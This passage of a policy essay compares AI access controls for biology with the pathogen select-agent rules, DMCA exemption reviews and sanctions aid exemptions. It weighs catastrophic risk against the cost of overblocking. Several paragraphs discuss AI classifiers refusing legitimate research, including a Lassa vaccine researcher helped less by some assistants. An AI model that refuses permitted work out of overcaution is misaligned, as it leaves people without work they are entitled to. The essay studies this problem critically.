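The pathogen programme publishes more about access than any AI company does. Its annual report gives the number of approvals, refusals, appeals, inspections and losses. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic*, laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses that year. A laboratory recovered one of the nine, and the other eight turned out to be record-keeping problems.

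These figures are still a poor measure of how much the rules hinder research. The report doesn't count scientists who chose a different organism to avoid the rules. It shows that 105 institutions gave up their registrations between 2015 and 2024, but not how many did so because of the burden. An AI company should publish similar counts for its access programmes, along with the rates at which its classifiers block legitimate requests and miss harmful ones. It would also need to survey people who never applied.

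Periodic review can help, but much depends on what happens if nobody acts. Under the DMCA, exemptions expire after three years. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) notes that the first round produced only two exemptions, while the Office recommended more than two dozen in 2024. Supporters must show that the prohibition harms lawful uses, or probably will, which gives them a reason to collect evidence. But three years is a long time in AI. The next review opened in June 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office (2026), and its cycle runs into 2027. By then, the researchers whose request failed in 2024 will have gone without an exemption for several generations of models.

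The pathogen list has the opposite default, since an agent stays on it until the government removes it. The government must review the list at least every two years, but *Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025) found no public criteria for removing an agent and calls the system a "regulatory one-way street". That phrase is slightly too strong for the list as a whole, which shrank from 79 agents to 66 after a presidential order in 2010. It fits the most restricted tier better, because the only two changes to that tier since its creation in 2012 were additions.

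AI policies would do better to put the expiry date on the safety margin than on the exemption. When a company widens a filter, it could state that the extra blocking will end after, say, three months unless new tests justify it. The two-year limit on part of Resolution 2664 made banks and aid groups reluctant to rely on the exemption. If the restriction expired instead, the uncertainty would fall on the provider, which has the data and can retrain the classifier. The restriction should also be reviewed early whenever a freely available model matches the restricted ability.

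### If one failure could be catastrophic

The aid exemptions allow for some aid reaching sanctioned groups, because the alternative is to leave people without food or medicine. It would be unacceptable for an AI model to give out pathogen designs that could start a pandemic at a similar rate. One successful attack could kill millions of people, and retraining the classifier after a design had leaked would not get it back.

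A clean record would offer little reassurance. If an exemption created a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, there would still be a 98% chance of no catastrophe in the first two years, which is how long the Council waited before making the ISIL and al-Qaida exemption permanent. To be 95% confident that the risk was below 1% a year, we would need about 300 years without a catastrophe. A lack of reported abuse is weak evidence of safety even for food aid, and it would be almost worthless for the most dangerous virology. The lack of reported thefts from pathogen laboratories is weak evidence for the same reason.

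This objection defeats any argument that AI companies can safely relax their strictest biology controls because aid exemptions went well. It is much weaker against a narrower filter for schoolwork or log analysis, where a mistake would not be catastrophic. Treating both cases alike would be similar to an early error in the pathogen rules, when the government applied the same controls to every listed agent and hampered work on the less dangerous ones. It later reserved its toughest requirements for a top tier that began with 13 agents.

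Blocking has risks even in the top tier. Wells and colleagues argue that rules that discourage research leave a country with fewer experts and less knowledge when an outbreak or attack comes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that natural pandemics have a 2% chance of occurring each year, engineered ones have a 1% chance, and each does 100 units of damage. The expected damage is 3 units a year. A filter that cuts the engineered risk to 0.9% lowers this to 2.9. But if the filter also delays vaccines enough to make every pandemic 3.5% more damaging, expected damage rises slightly above 3, so the filter does more harm than good.

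Nobody knows whether the real effects are that large. Wells and colleagues acknowledge that there is no mechanism for evaluating whether the pathogen rules reduce risk at all. Dias and colleagues found that research became less efficient but that there was more of it. The government raised funding while it tightened the rules, which probably offset much of the burden. Scientists blocked by an AI filter usually get no such compensation.

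The reply supports admitting defenders more strongly than it supports opening the strongest models to everyone, since attackers would benefit from open access too. The argument matters most for people whom vetting tends to miss. Lassa virus is on the American list, and the researcher who answered Nigeria's call for a vaccine got more help from DeepSeek than from ChatGPT or Claude. If access programmes admit mainly well-documented American institutions, they will leave out many of the scientists who work where Lassa outbreaks happen.
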